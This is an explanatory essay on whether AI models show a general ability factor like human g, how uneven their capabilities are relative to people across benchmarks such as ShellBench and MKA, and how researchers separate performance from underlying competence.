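In people, a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in test scores, according to a review of the evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). With ten tests, the formula gives an average correlation of roughly 0.33 to 0.56. General factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with each other, so the factor doesn't depend on the particular tests used. It also predicts how people do in education and at work. Human abilities are clearly less separate than the fish saying suggests, but the general factor leaves about half the variation unexplained, so someone can easily be good with words and poor at geometry.

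These correlations don't show that g is a single mental capacity. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests could correlate simply because they draw on some of the same skills. Suppose there are ten unrelated skills, and every test draws equally on six of them. Any two tests must share at least two skills, so every correlation is positive. Two tests that share four skills correlate at 4/6, or about 0.67, without any general ability. Other theorists think that skills start out separate and help each other grow. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that a single capacity causes it.

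Animal researchers ask whether the mouse that is best at one kind of problem is also good at others. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016) judged that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to show, especially in primates, that the statistical factor measured it. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports similar evidence for pigeons.

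In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities in animals and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. An animal's score on one test therefore typically accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation on another (0.185 squared is 0.034). They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and warn that methods which reduce many scores to a few components can mislead when researchers misapply them.

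The formula shows one way this can happen. An average correlation of 0.185 across five tests gives a first component with 35 per cent of the variance, which seems close to the human range, but five unrelated tests would give 20 per cent. With ten tests, the same correlation gives only 27 per cent. An animal study with few tests can therefore report a general factor that looks large even when the correlations between the tests are small.

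Results also differ by species. After comparing apes with children, Esther Herrmann and colleagues looked at differences between individuals. They found that a single factor could not account for the chimpanzees' scores, according to *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012).

In 2022 Aellen and colleagues tested wild-caught cleaner wrasse, the fish that inspired the imaginary wrassebot, and found three factors of about equal size instead of a general one. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) re-analysed the data using a factor that weights every test equally, and reported that all the tests correlated positively with it. This is weaker evidence for a general factor unless the analysis corrects for each test being part of the total, because even four unrelated tests would each correlate at 0.5 with their sum.

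Most of these studies compare individuals of one species, while the fish saying compares species, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. Among children, swimming and climbing scores probably correlate positively, because fit children do better at both. Among trout, squirrels and goats, the correlation would surely be negative. So a general factor in mice wouldn't contradict the nutcracker experiments, and the nutcrackers' special memory for places doesn't show that abilities are separate within a species. Correlations depend on which group is tested, and this matters a great deal for AI.

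### AI models

Krakauer treated AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the benchmarks he relied on most, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in scores on these five, far more than in people, and all five had almost equal weight in it.

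Larger samples give lower but still high figures. Krakauer cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance in scores on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks and concludes that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

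The research organisation Epoch AI looked at rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

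| Test-takers | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People, many studies (Krakauer's review) | Varied mental tests | 40–60% of variance on one component |
| Animals, pooled studies (Poirier and colleagues) | 555 pairs of abilities | Average correlation 0.185 |
| 591 AI models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 benchmarks | About 66% on one factor |
| 156 AI models (Haznitrama and colleagues) | 10 benchmarks | 75% on one factor |
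| 19 AI models (Krakauer) | 5 benchmarks | 90% on one component |
| AI models, at least 5 for each pair of tests (Epoch AI) | Pairs of benchmarks | Median rank correlation 0.73 |

If scores move together this closely, one number per model ought to predict most of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

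score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent. If α is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit below scores 12. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, but the formula can still compare two models that never took the same test. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71 per cent of the variance on average.

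Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very good in its specialty.

These results are hard to reconcile with comparing language models to fish and monkeys, each best at its own thing. The models are more like successive versions of the same jeep. This result wasn't inevitable, since other AI programs have behaved much more like Armer's vehicles. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention a competition for programs that play many video games, in which different algorithms did best at different games.

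The correlations are also relevant to the fair-test claim. A model that does much worse than its rivals on one benchmark will probably trail them on others too, so its developer can't easily argue that the test didn't suit it. But if every model does badly on a test that people find easy, we can't tell from the correlations among the models whether the test is fair.

### Why the correlations are so high

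If children aged 4 to 14 took a reading test and a long-jump test, their scores would correlate strongly, because the older children would do better at both. Within a single class, the correlation might nearly vanish. Comparing AI models from different years creates the same problem. GPT-2, from 2019, is worse than a 2025 model at practically everything, so including both raises the correlations between tests. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks with scores from a wide range of years tend to correlate more strongly for this reason.

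Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After this correction, the correlations still averaged 0.71, and one component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. So the improvement in newer models doesn't fully explain the general factor, at least for these 19 models.

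Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor in AI test scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. The factor was no longer needed in a statistical model that accounted for size separately. People have no equivalent, since they don't differ tenfold in their number of brain cells. The factor may still be real, because larger models may be better at many things, but a general factor in AI can reflect how much developers spent, which human g does not.

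The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to shorter periods. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, one component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance on the five benchmarks. Among seven from April to September 2024, it accounted for 77 per cent. For the next period he had only four models and four benchmarks, and the figure was 64 per cent. Krakauer thinks developers had all been making larger versions of the same design, then began to specialise in areas such as tool use and long chains of reasoning.

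That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With seven models and five benchmarks, randomly shuffled scores put 58 per cent or more of the variance on one component about one time in twenty. With only four models, chance could easily produce 64 per cent, and Krakauer says that figure is only descriptive. The benchmarks were also getting too easy. When nearly every model gets most of the school arithmetic right, the remaining differences may be largely noise, which would weaken the correlations even if the models had not specialised.

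After Krakauer removed the general component, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He took this to mean that gains in one ability partly reduce another. But the calculation would produce a similar figure without any such trade-off. Once a model's overall level is removed, the remaining differences above and below that level roughly cancel out, and five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. A pupil who is improving in every subject still has some subjects below their own average. It is more informative that competition mathematics still grouped with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, though no second component in any of his analyses was larger than chance would explain.

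In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a larger set of benchmarks, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and a much smaller second component is on the borderline of significance. Models that score high on the second component are good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the name. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their formula, which underestimated Claude's scores on a coding benchmark and overestimated them on a benchmark that uses images. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was known for concentrating on coding.

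Epoch AI asks why one dimension dominates. One possibility is that it is "deep", meaning that a single underlying ability governs how models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. Alternatively, it could be "contingent", meaning that developers may have to work on each ability separately, and scores may rise together only because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay for all of them. The animals in Reavis's fable, for example, took every subject. If they had been able to learn, the older pupils would have beaten the younger ones at both running and swimming, even if neither subject helped with the other.

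Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, since models built to excel at coding were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though it would also make sense if such training generalised well. A clearer test would be to check whether models' scores followed the general dimension on a benchmark of some unusual skill that no developer had trained for. Outsiders would find this hard to do because they don't know what was in the training data.

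Whether the dimension is deep or contingent matters for the progress claim. If it is deep, a developer who improves a model's programming can expect gains in abilities nobody has thought to test. If it is contingent, an ability that no customer asks for could stay poor while every published score goes up. The existing correlations can't rule out the second possibility because they cover only abilities that have benchmarks, and developers often choose which scores to publish.

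### How models can rise together and still be uneven

High correlations seem to conflict with the common observation that AI is jagged. A small invented example shows why they don't.

| Test-taker | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 30 |
| Model C | 95 | 50 |
| Person | 30 | 98 |

Across the three models, the correlation between the tests is 0.999, so one component accounts for practically all the variance. Model C does better than B across the tests, and B does better than A. Compared only with one another, the models seem to differ in a single general ability. But every model is much better at mathematics than at clocks, while the person is better at clocks than at mathematics.

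The two facts are compatible because correlation doesn't depend on the average level of each test, which is subtracted at the start of the calculation. Adding 45 points to every model's clock score would leave the correlation unchanged, but Model C would then score 95 on both tests and would no longer be uneven. Correlation measures whether the test-takers who are ahead on one test tend to be ahead on the other, whereas jaggedness is about score levels, usually compared with people's. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that the g factor is a feature of a population and doesn't measure how general any one agent is.

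Adding the person to the calculation as a fourth test-taker lowers the correlation from 0.999 to −0.26. The straight line that fits the models almost perfectly predicts that someone who scores 30 at mathematics will get about 2 on clocks, but the person gets 98. The original figure was correct for the three models, and the person doesn't belong to the same population.

The same line predicts that a model with perfect mathematics would score about 53 on clocks. Every new model could therefore beat the last one at both tasks, with the correlation staying near 1, and the models would still get nearly half the clocks wrong when they reached a perfect mathematics score. An index fitted to AI models is therefore better evidence of their past progress than of how much they still have to improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, close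 to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Without human scores on the same tests, we can't tell from that figure how close the models are to people.

Haznitrama and colleagues found something like the invented example in real data. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was a set of visual patterns with a piece missing. In another, the test-taker had to work out a sorting rule that changed without warning. In the third, the test-taker opened boxes to find hidden tokens and lost marks for going back to boxes that could not contain one.

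Eleven people also took the box test, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. Their main difficulty was memory, since they did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the full record, but several scored near zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the experimenters added a text description that contained no information beyond what was in the picture, so its difficulty was in using what the picture showed.

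Across the ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, so models that were better in general were mostly better on these tests too. But only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the same versions of the tests as people did, and they matched people about as closely as people match each other. The other eight showed no such agreement or tended to do relatively well where people struggled. This supports the different-means claim, since a model and a person can earn similar totals while making their mistakes in different places. The support is modest, because the comparison covers only ten models and eleven people.

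A 2026 extension of the Epoch index covers both people and AI models. A single number for each test-taker did not work, because most people score nearly perfectly on some visual puzzles and no better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. The extension therefore gives each test-taker four numbers, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests. The four numbers predict test scores that were not used to fit them much better than a single number does.

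At the end of August 2026, the calculation placed the best models above every level of human expertise on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though this may reflect recall more than the ability to do science. They were about level with a skilled generalist on practical tasks, and probably ahead of the average person but behind experts on abstract puzzles. The human positions are uncertain, because only 6 per cent of the table had scores and the calculation needed added assumptions to settle on four dimensions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs put the human levels in different places, and in those runs the best models were still behind the average person on puzzles.

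## Measurements of AI models against people, task by task

The best AI models of late 2026 are still very uneven by human standards. Whether they are becoming less uneven depends on which tasks are measured. On tests that are at least a year old, the lowest scores have mostly been catching up with the highest. But researchers keep setting longer and messier tasks, and keep finding some that the newest models do badly.

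### The jaggedness index

Comparing a model's scores on different tests requires a common scale, because 60 per cent can be excellent on one test and poor on another. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed using the spread of human scores as the unit. For each task, they work out how far the model is from the human average:

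z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people differ. If human scores follow a bell curve, a z of 1 means the model scored higher than about 84 per cent of people, and a z of −1 means it scored lower than about 84 per cent.

They then clip extreme scores so that a single task at which computers far outperform people, such as long multiplication, doesn't outweigh all the others. With a limit of 3, which only about one person in 740 would exceed, any z above 3 counts as 3 and any z below −3 counts as −3.

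The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √(Σ(z − z̄)² / N)

A model gets 0 if it is equally far ahead of people on every task or equally far behind them on every task.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. The tests are AIME, a 15-question American mathematics exam for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

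| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. That distance is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro has the lower J because it improved far more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

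Two tasks can only illustrate the method, which is all Morris and colleagues use them for. The example also shows that the index depends heavily on the comparison group and the test. The people who took AIME were unusually good at mathematics, while the puzzle-solvers were not selected for any similar ability. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indexes to about 2.0 and 1.3. A perfect score on the exam gives a z of only 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro could hardly have pulled further ahead in mathematics however much it had improved, and this ceiling accounts for some of the smoothing.

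Clipping can hide unevenness in the same way. A model that is ten standard deviations ahead of people at one task and four ahead at another counts as perfectly smooth, because both scores are clipped to the same value.

### What the index can say about the normality claim

The average human profile has an index of 0, even though people are much better at recognising faces than at multiplying long numbers, because the average person is by definition average at both. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jaggedness is an anthropocentric idea, and that a model with the same peaks and valleys as people would count as smooth. A dolphin would count as jagged, and so would people if dolphins were the baseline.

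A high index shows that a model's strengths differ from people's. It can't show that AI is less balanced than other kinds of agent, and it can't test the claim that every capable agent is uneven, because people are the baseline and so count as even by definition.

It can test whether a model is more uneven than an individual person, which is a narrower question. Nobody is exactly average at everything, so individuals have indexes above 0. If two tests correlate at 0.45, which is about typical of mental tests in people, and scores follow the bell curve, people's indexes will average about 0.4. Only about one person in 240 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro was on its two tests, but about one in 12 would be as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro. This calculation is rough because the two human groups were different, but it gives some support to the normality claim, since the newer model's unevenness on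 those two tests was not extraordinary.

The index depends on the choice of tests, though. Using tasks that people hardly ever fail could produce a much higher index, because the human standard deviation on those tasks is tiny and a few mistakes put a model several standard deviations behind.

### The profile of 2025

*A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, covers a broader range of abilities than two tests can. Its ten domains are worth 10 points each, and a well-educated adult is supposed to score 100.

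| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total score, but its scores were slightly more uneven across the ten domains. The standard deviation rose from 2.7 points to 3.1 because reasoning, mathematics and hearing improved a lot while three domains did not improve. The Gemini models showed the opposite pattern in the two-test example, but the two results don't conflict because they cover different abilities.

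The human profile is flat here too, because the scale stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 gets no extra credit for knowing more than any one person, so the spread measures only how much its shortfalls vary. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the models tested in 2025 did not qualify as AGI under this definition, because it requires parity with people across the whole profile, and extra knowledge can't make up for missing memory.

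### Newer results

Vision was one of GPT-5's weaker domains, and poor vision still causes many of the AI mistakes that people find baffling. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the best model read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. Later results on simple pictures are better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try.

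The questions come in groups of four close variants. When a model had to get all four right every time, the top five models averaged only 85.8 per cent, and 73 per cent of all the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks. A person who can count mugs once can almost always do it four times, but these models are still somewhat less consistent.

Professional work with pictures is harder. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, contains 200 tasks written by experts in 83 occupations. An agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) might have to read building plans, radiographs or maps and produce a finished report. The tasks have 14,284 marking criteria in total. Singh and colleagues called a criterion routine if each of four earlier models had passed it at least twice in three tries, and put the rest in a second group.

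Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all scored above 95 per cent on the routine criteria. On the second group, Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 56.6 per cent, and Astra scored 50.2. Much of this gap comes from how the criteria were sorted, because any test will look uneven if its makers separate what earlier models could all do from what at least one of them couldn't.

Singh and colleagues also took away Gemini 4 Carbon's tool for looking at images but let it write and run programs. Its score on the second group fell by only about six points. The model turned pictures into patterns of text characters and read those, or wrote programs to measure the drawings. This worked fairly well for clean technical drawings, although it took up to 4.6 times as much computation and missed fine details, such as parts that would sit too close together. It failed on photographs and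 medical images, where scores fell by 34 to 72 points.

That is good evidence that a model can reach the same end as a person by different means on some tasks, but not on others that seem closely related. The model could get the dimensions of a machine part without looking at the picture in the ordinary way, but it could not read an ultrasound scan like that. Only testing showed which tasks the different method worked for.

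Results on everyday errands are similarly mixed. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in November 2026 on 100 tasks based on real requests to AI assistants. Each task came with a realistic clutter of files, emails and calendars. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 per cent of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4 per cent.

In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at. One restaurant looked open in an old listing, but an email showed that it was closed for a private party. The models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, and passed only 152. Most of the failures, 331 of them, came solely from not naming the files they had relied on, which the request had asked for. The models nearly always did what looks like the hard part, and usually failed at what looks like the easy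 part. (Whether such a failure shows a missing ability or a fussy test is a question for controlled experiments.)

Neither ShellBench nor MKA compares its scores with those of people attempting the same tasks under the same conditions. A busy person who had to satisfy every criterion might not do much better than 62.5 per cent on errands, even though that score sounds poor.

### A profile of abilities behind the scores

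Benchmarks test several abilities at once, so a low score on errands could come from poor planning, poor memory or something else. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues tried to separate these abilities in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how heavily each of about 19,500 benchmark questions drew on various abilities. They then used a statistical model to infer an AI system's level of each ability from which questions it got right, much as one can judge how high an athlete can jump from which bars they clear.

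The study covered six older or smaller systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, o4-mini and GPT-5-nano. All six had similar strengths and weaknesses, and scores varied far more between abilities than between systems. The systems were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects. This fits the finding that models' scores on many tests rise and fall together, even though each model remains uneven across abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly in planning, where it scored far higher than the other five.

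The shape of the profile is less certain than the agreement among the systems. On average, the systems correctly answered 59.0 per cent of the questions that needed factual knowledge and 56.8 per cent of those that needed reasoning about how to use things. The statistical model turned this small difference into a roughly eightyfold difference in ability. It could do so because most of the questions needed both, so the estimates depend heavily on the difficulty ratings and on assumptions about how abilities combine. Prunty and colleagues also warn that a rating of 4 for one ability may not be as demanding as a 4 for another. They have not yet measured any people this way, so the profile shows the AI systems' relative strengths on this scale, but not where they do better or worse than a human worker.

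### Taste, judgment and editing

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, called it "Jagged AGI" in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2026. By AGI he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 is almost at that level, and that simple errors and invented facts are no longer what holds it back.

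Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched the course, wrote about each of the 35 major works on the reading list, and built a website. Mollick checked the site, partly with other AI models, and found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and when he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. The model noticed none of these problems itself, though it could fix each one in minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

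Mollick also asked for an original piece of research. Fable 5.2 chose to study company registration fees, found the data and estimated that registrations in Colorado rose about 17 per cent when the fee fell from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It was also 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

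None of these weaknesses is a domain in *A Definition of AGI*, so a model could in principle get all 100 points and still keep writing after it should have stopped. But Mollick's tasks would not have revealed every weakness in the 2025 profile. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (July 2026), still listed the inability to go on learning as people do among the main gaps. The gaps a user notices have probably moved, with some of the old ones still open.

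Mollick's account is one expert's impression of tasks he chose himself. Nobody compared the results with human work in a blind test, and he admits it is sometimes hard to tell a weakness of the AI from a difference in taste or a vague request. Still, he reports both successes and failures in detail, and he is well qualified to judge a business plan or a research paper in his field.

### Why the profile is uneven

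*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of one cause. Bhatia trained a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model's entire vocabulary was 17 symbols, for the tiles, the empty square and the end of the game. Each training example gave a scrambled board, followed by the moves a program used to solve it.

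After a million examples, the model solved 99.9 per cent of new scrambled boards. It had not memorised them, since there are over ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to end the game. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

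The training data explains this. Bhatia had scrambled the boards at random, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million examples would most likely include none. Each example solution did include the last move, but only after a long series of other moves, never as the first move.

People, by contrast, start this puzzle with easy boards, so it seems absurd to us that anyone could master the hard ones and fail the easiest. How easy a board is for the model depends on how closely it resembles the training examples, and has little to do with the number of moves. This explains jaggedness better than the fish comparison does, because nothing about the model's design makes the one-move board harder. The obvious remedy is to include some easy boards in the training data.

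Commercial language models have seen vastly more varied data, so the toy example shows how such gaps can arise, but not how common they are. A second cause is later training, where developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model can attempt millions of programming problems and get a reliable reward each time, because each program either passes its tests or fails. Computers can judge much less reliably whether an essay should have been longer. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable rewards may make models more jagged, because it pushes them towards specific goals.

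This fits Mollick's list well, since taste, judgment and editing are all hard to check. It also fits Singh and colleagues' observation that agents often convert documents to plain text and lose the pictures, even when the model could have processed them directly. They attribute this to training that centres on programming.

Checkable rewards can't be the whole explanation, however. A developer could easily generate a million pictures of clocks, each labeled with the correct time, and reward a model for reading them. Counting mugs is just as easy to check. If models were bad at these tasks, it was probably because they handled pictures less well than text, or because developers hadn't thought the skill worth training. Such gaps support the normality claim only in a weak sense. The way companies train AI now makes them likely, but a capable system need not have them.

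### Whether the gaps are closing

AI models have often caught up with people quickly on individual tasks. In late 2023, on a new and hard test of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates scored 65 per cent and the best model scored 39. According to Margondai and colleagues, models passed the experts within about a year, and in other cases where models have overtaken people, it has usually taken one or two years.

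The elementary questions are a more telling case because Kelly and colleagues chose the original ones for the embarrassing mistakes models made on them. In May and June 2026, they kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the mistake looked absurd. By November, the best models got nearly all of the final set right on a single try. In its announcement, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google also reported significant progress over six months.

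*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of professional spreadsheet work, shows a wide but closing gap. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 38.3 per cent, 28 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

AI models can also get worse at a task after catching up with people on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He had thought models no longer had this weakness. His evidence is mostly users' reactions, which were largely negative, but we would expect such declines if developers have to keep training for each ability separately.

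The best evidence for new gaps comes from long tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on research engineering in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. The models in that comparison are now well out of date, but in June 2026 a benchmark of projects that would take several weeks suggested a similar pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

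*MA-Bench* (2026), which tests military planning, found the same kind of failure. The best model got 62 per cent of the items right, and models failed mostly by leaving things out. Omissions are harder to spot than errors, because a reader has to know what should have been there.

Models complete long projects perfectly less often partly because those projects have more requirements. Suppose a model meets each requirement 95 per cent of the time, and its failures are unrelated. It will meet every requirement 66 per cent of the time on a task with eight of them, but less than 3 per cent of the time on a task with 71, the average in MKA, even though it is equally good at each part. A very low rate of perfect work on long projects therefore needn't mean that the model lacks some special ability they require, although customers will be just as dissatisfied either way.

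But unrelated slips don't explain all the failures. In ShellBench, each model tried each task three times under the same settings. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 62.5 per cent of its attempts. If it had been equally likely to fail any task, it would have passed about 24 per cent of the tasks all three times and about 95 per cent at least once. It actually passed 48.8 per cent all three times and 75.1 per cent at least once, so it failed about a quarter of the tasks on every attempt. Its abilities therefore differ from task to task.

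AI models can also do some long tasks. Salapa (2026), in *kw-bench*, set tasks based on real investigations in fields such as auditing and tax, where the answer exists but is scattered through inconsistent records. A leading model did in minutes, for a few dollars, work that had taken specialists weeks. These tasks have answers that are exact to the cent, and developers can most easily train models on problems like that. The long projects that models still do badly tend to require someone to decide what matters. This pattern fits the checkable-rewards explanation better than the idea that AI simply gets worse as tasks get longer.

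All this makes it hard to say whether AI is becoming less uneven overall. People who build benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. New benchmarks will therefore show gaps as long as any exist, even if the gaps are becoming rarer. Old benchmarks have the opposite bias, since developers have had time to improve their models' performance on them. A fair answer would require giving the same broad list of tasks, including long ones, to a sample of people and to each new generation of models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar method, which compares an AI system with a human sample in ten areas of thinking, but its three example profiles are of hypothetical systems.

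## Controlled tests of whether a failure shows a missing ability

The agents that chose the right restaurant and then failed for not naming their files may have lacked an ability, or the test may have been too fussy. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced this problem, and they separate performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is the ability the tester wants to know about. Performance can understate competence, as when a student who knows the subject fails an exam through nerves, or overstate it, as when a student who knows nothing passes by copying. The fair-test claim is that a system's performance has fallen short of its competence. Sometimes that is true, and a good experiment can show it.

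### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected this distinction, and described how it had helped the study of infants and apes.

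Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists tested them with puppet shows that they only had to watch. The babies stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so apparently they already knew that things fall. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require speech, his failure made it more likely that he really lacked the ability to learn grammar.

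Firestone wants the same care taken when testing machines. In one experiment, people could recognise a photograph from a small patch of it, but their accuracy dropped steeply once the patch shrank below a certain size. The accuracy of image-recognition networks fell gradually, and the experimenters concluded that people and networks recognise things in fundamentally different ways. But they had chosen the patches to suit people. When other researchers chose patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped steeply too.

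Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They think researchers are quick to question a model's successes but too ready to accept its failures as evidence that it lacks an ability. One study they discuss, by Hu and Frank, tested whether models had learned English grammar. An experimenter can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, because having to answer a question is an auxiliary demand. A model can follow the rules of grammar without being good at answering questions about them.

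A model can also fail because it has done too little computation. One experimental model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds of internal processing the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it switched to "glow sticks". Memorised answers can also interfere. Some small networks that had already learned a general method for clock arithmetic kept making mistakes until further training removed the answers they had memorised.

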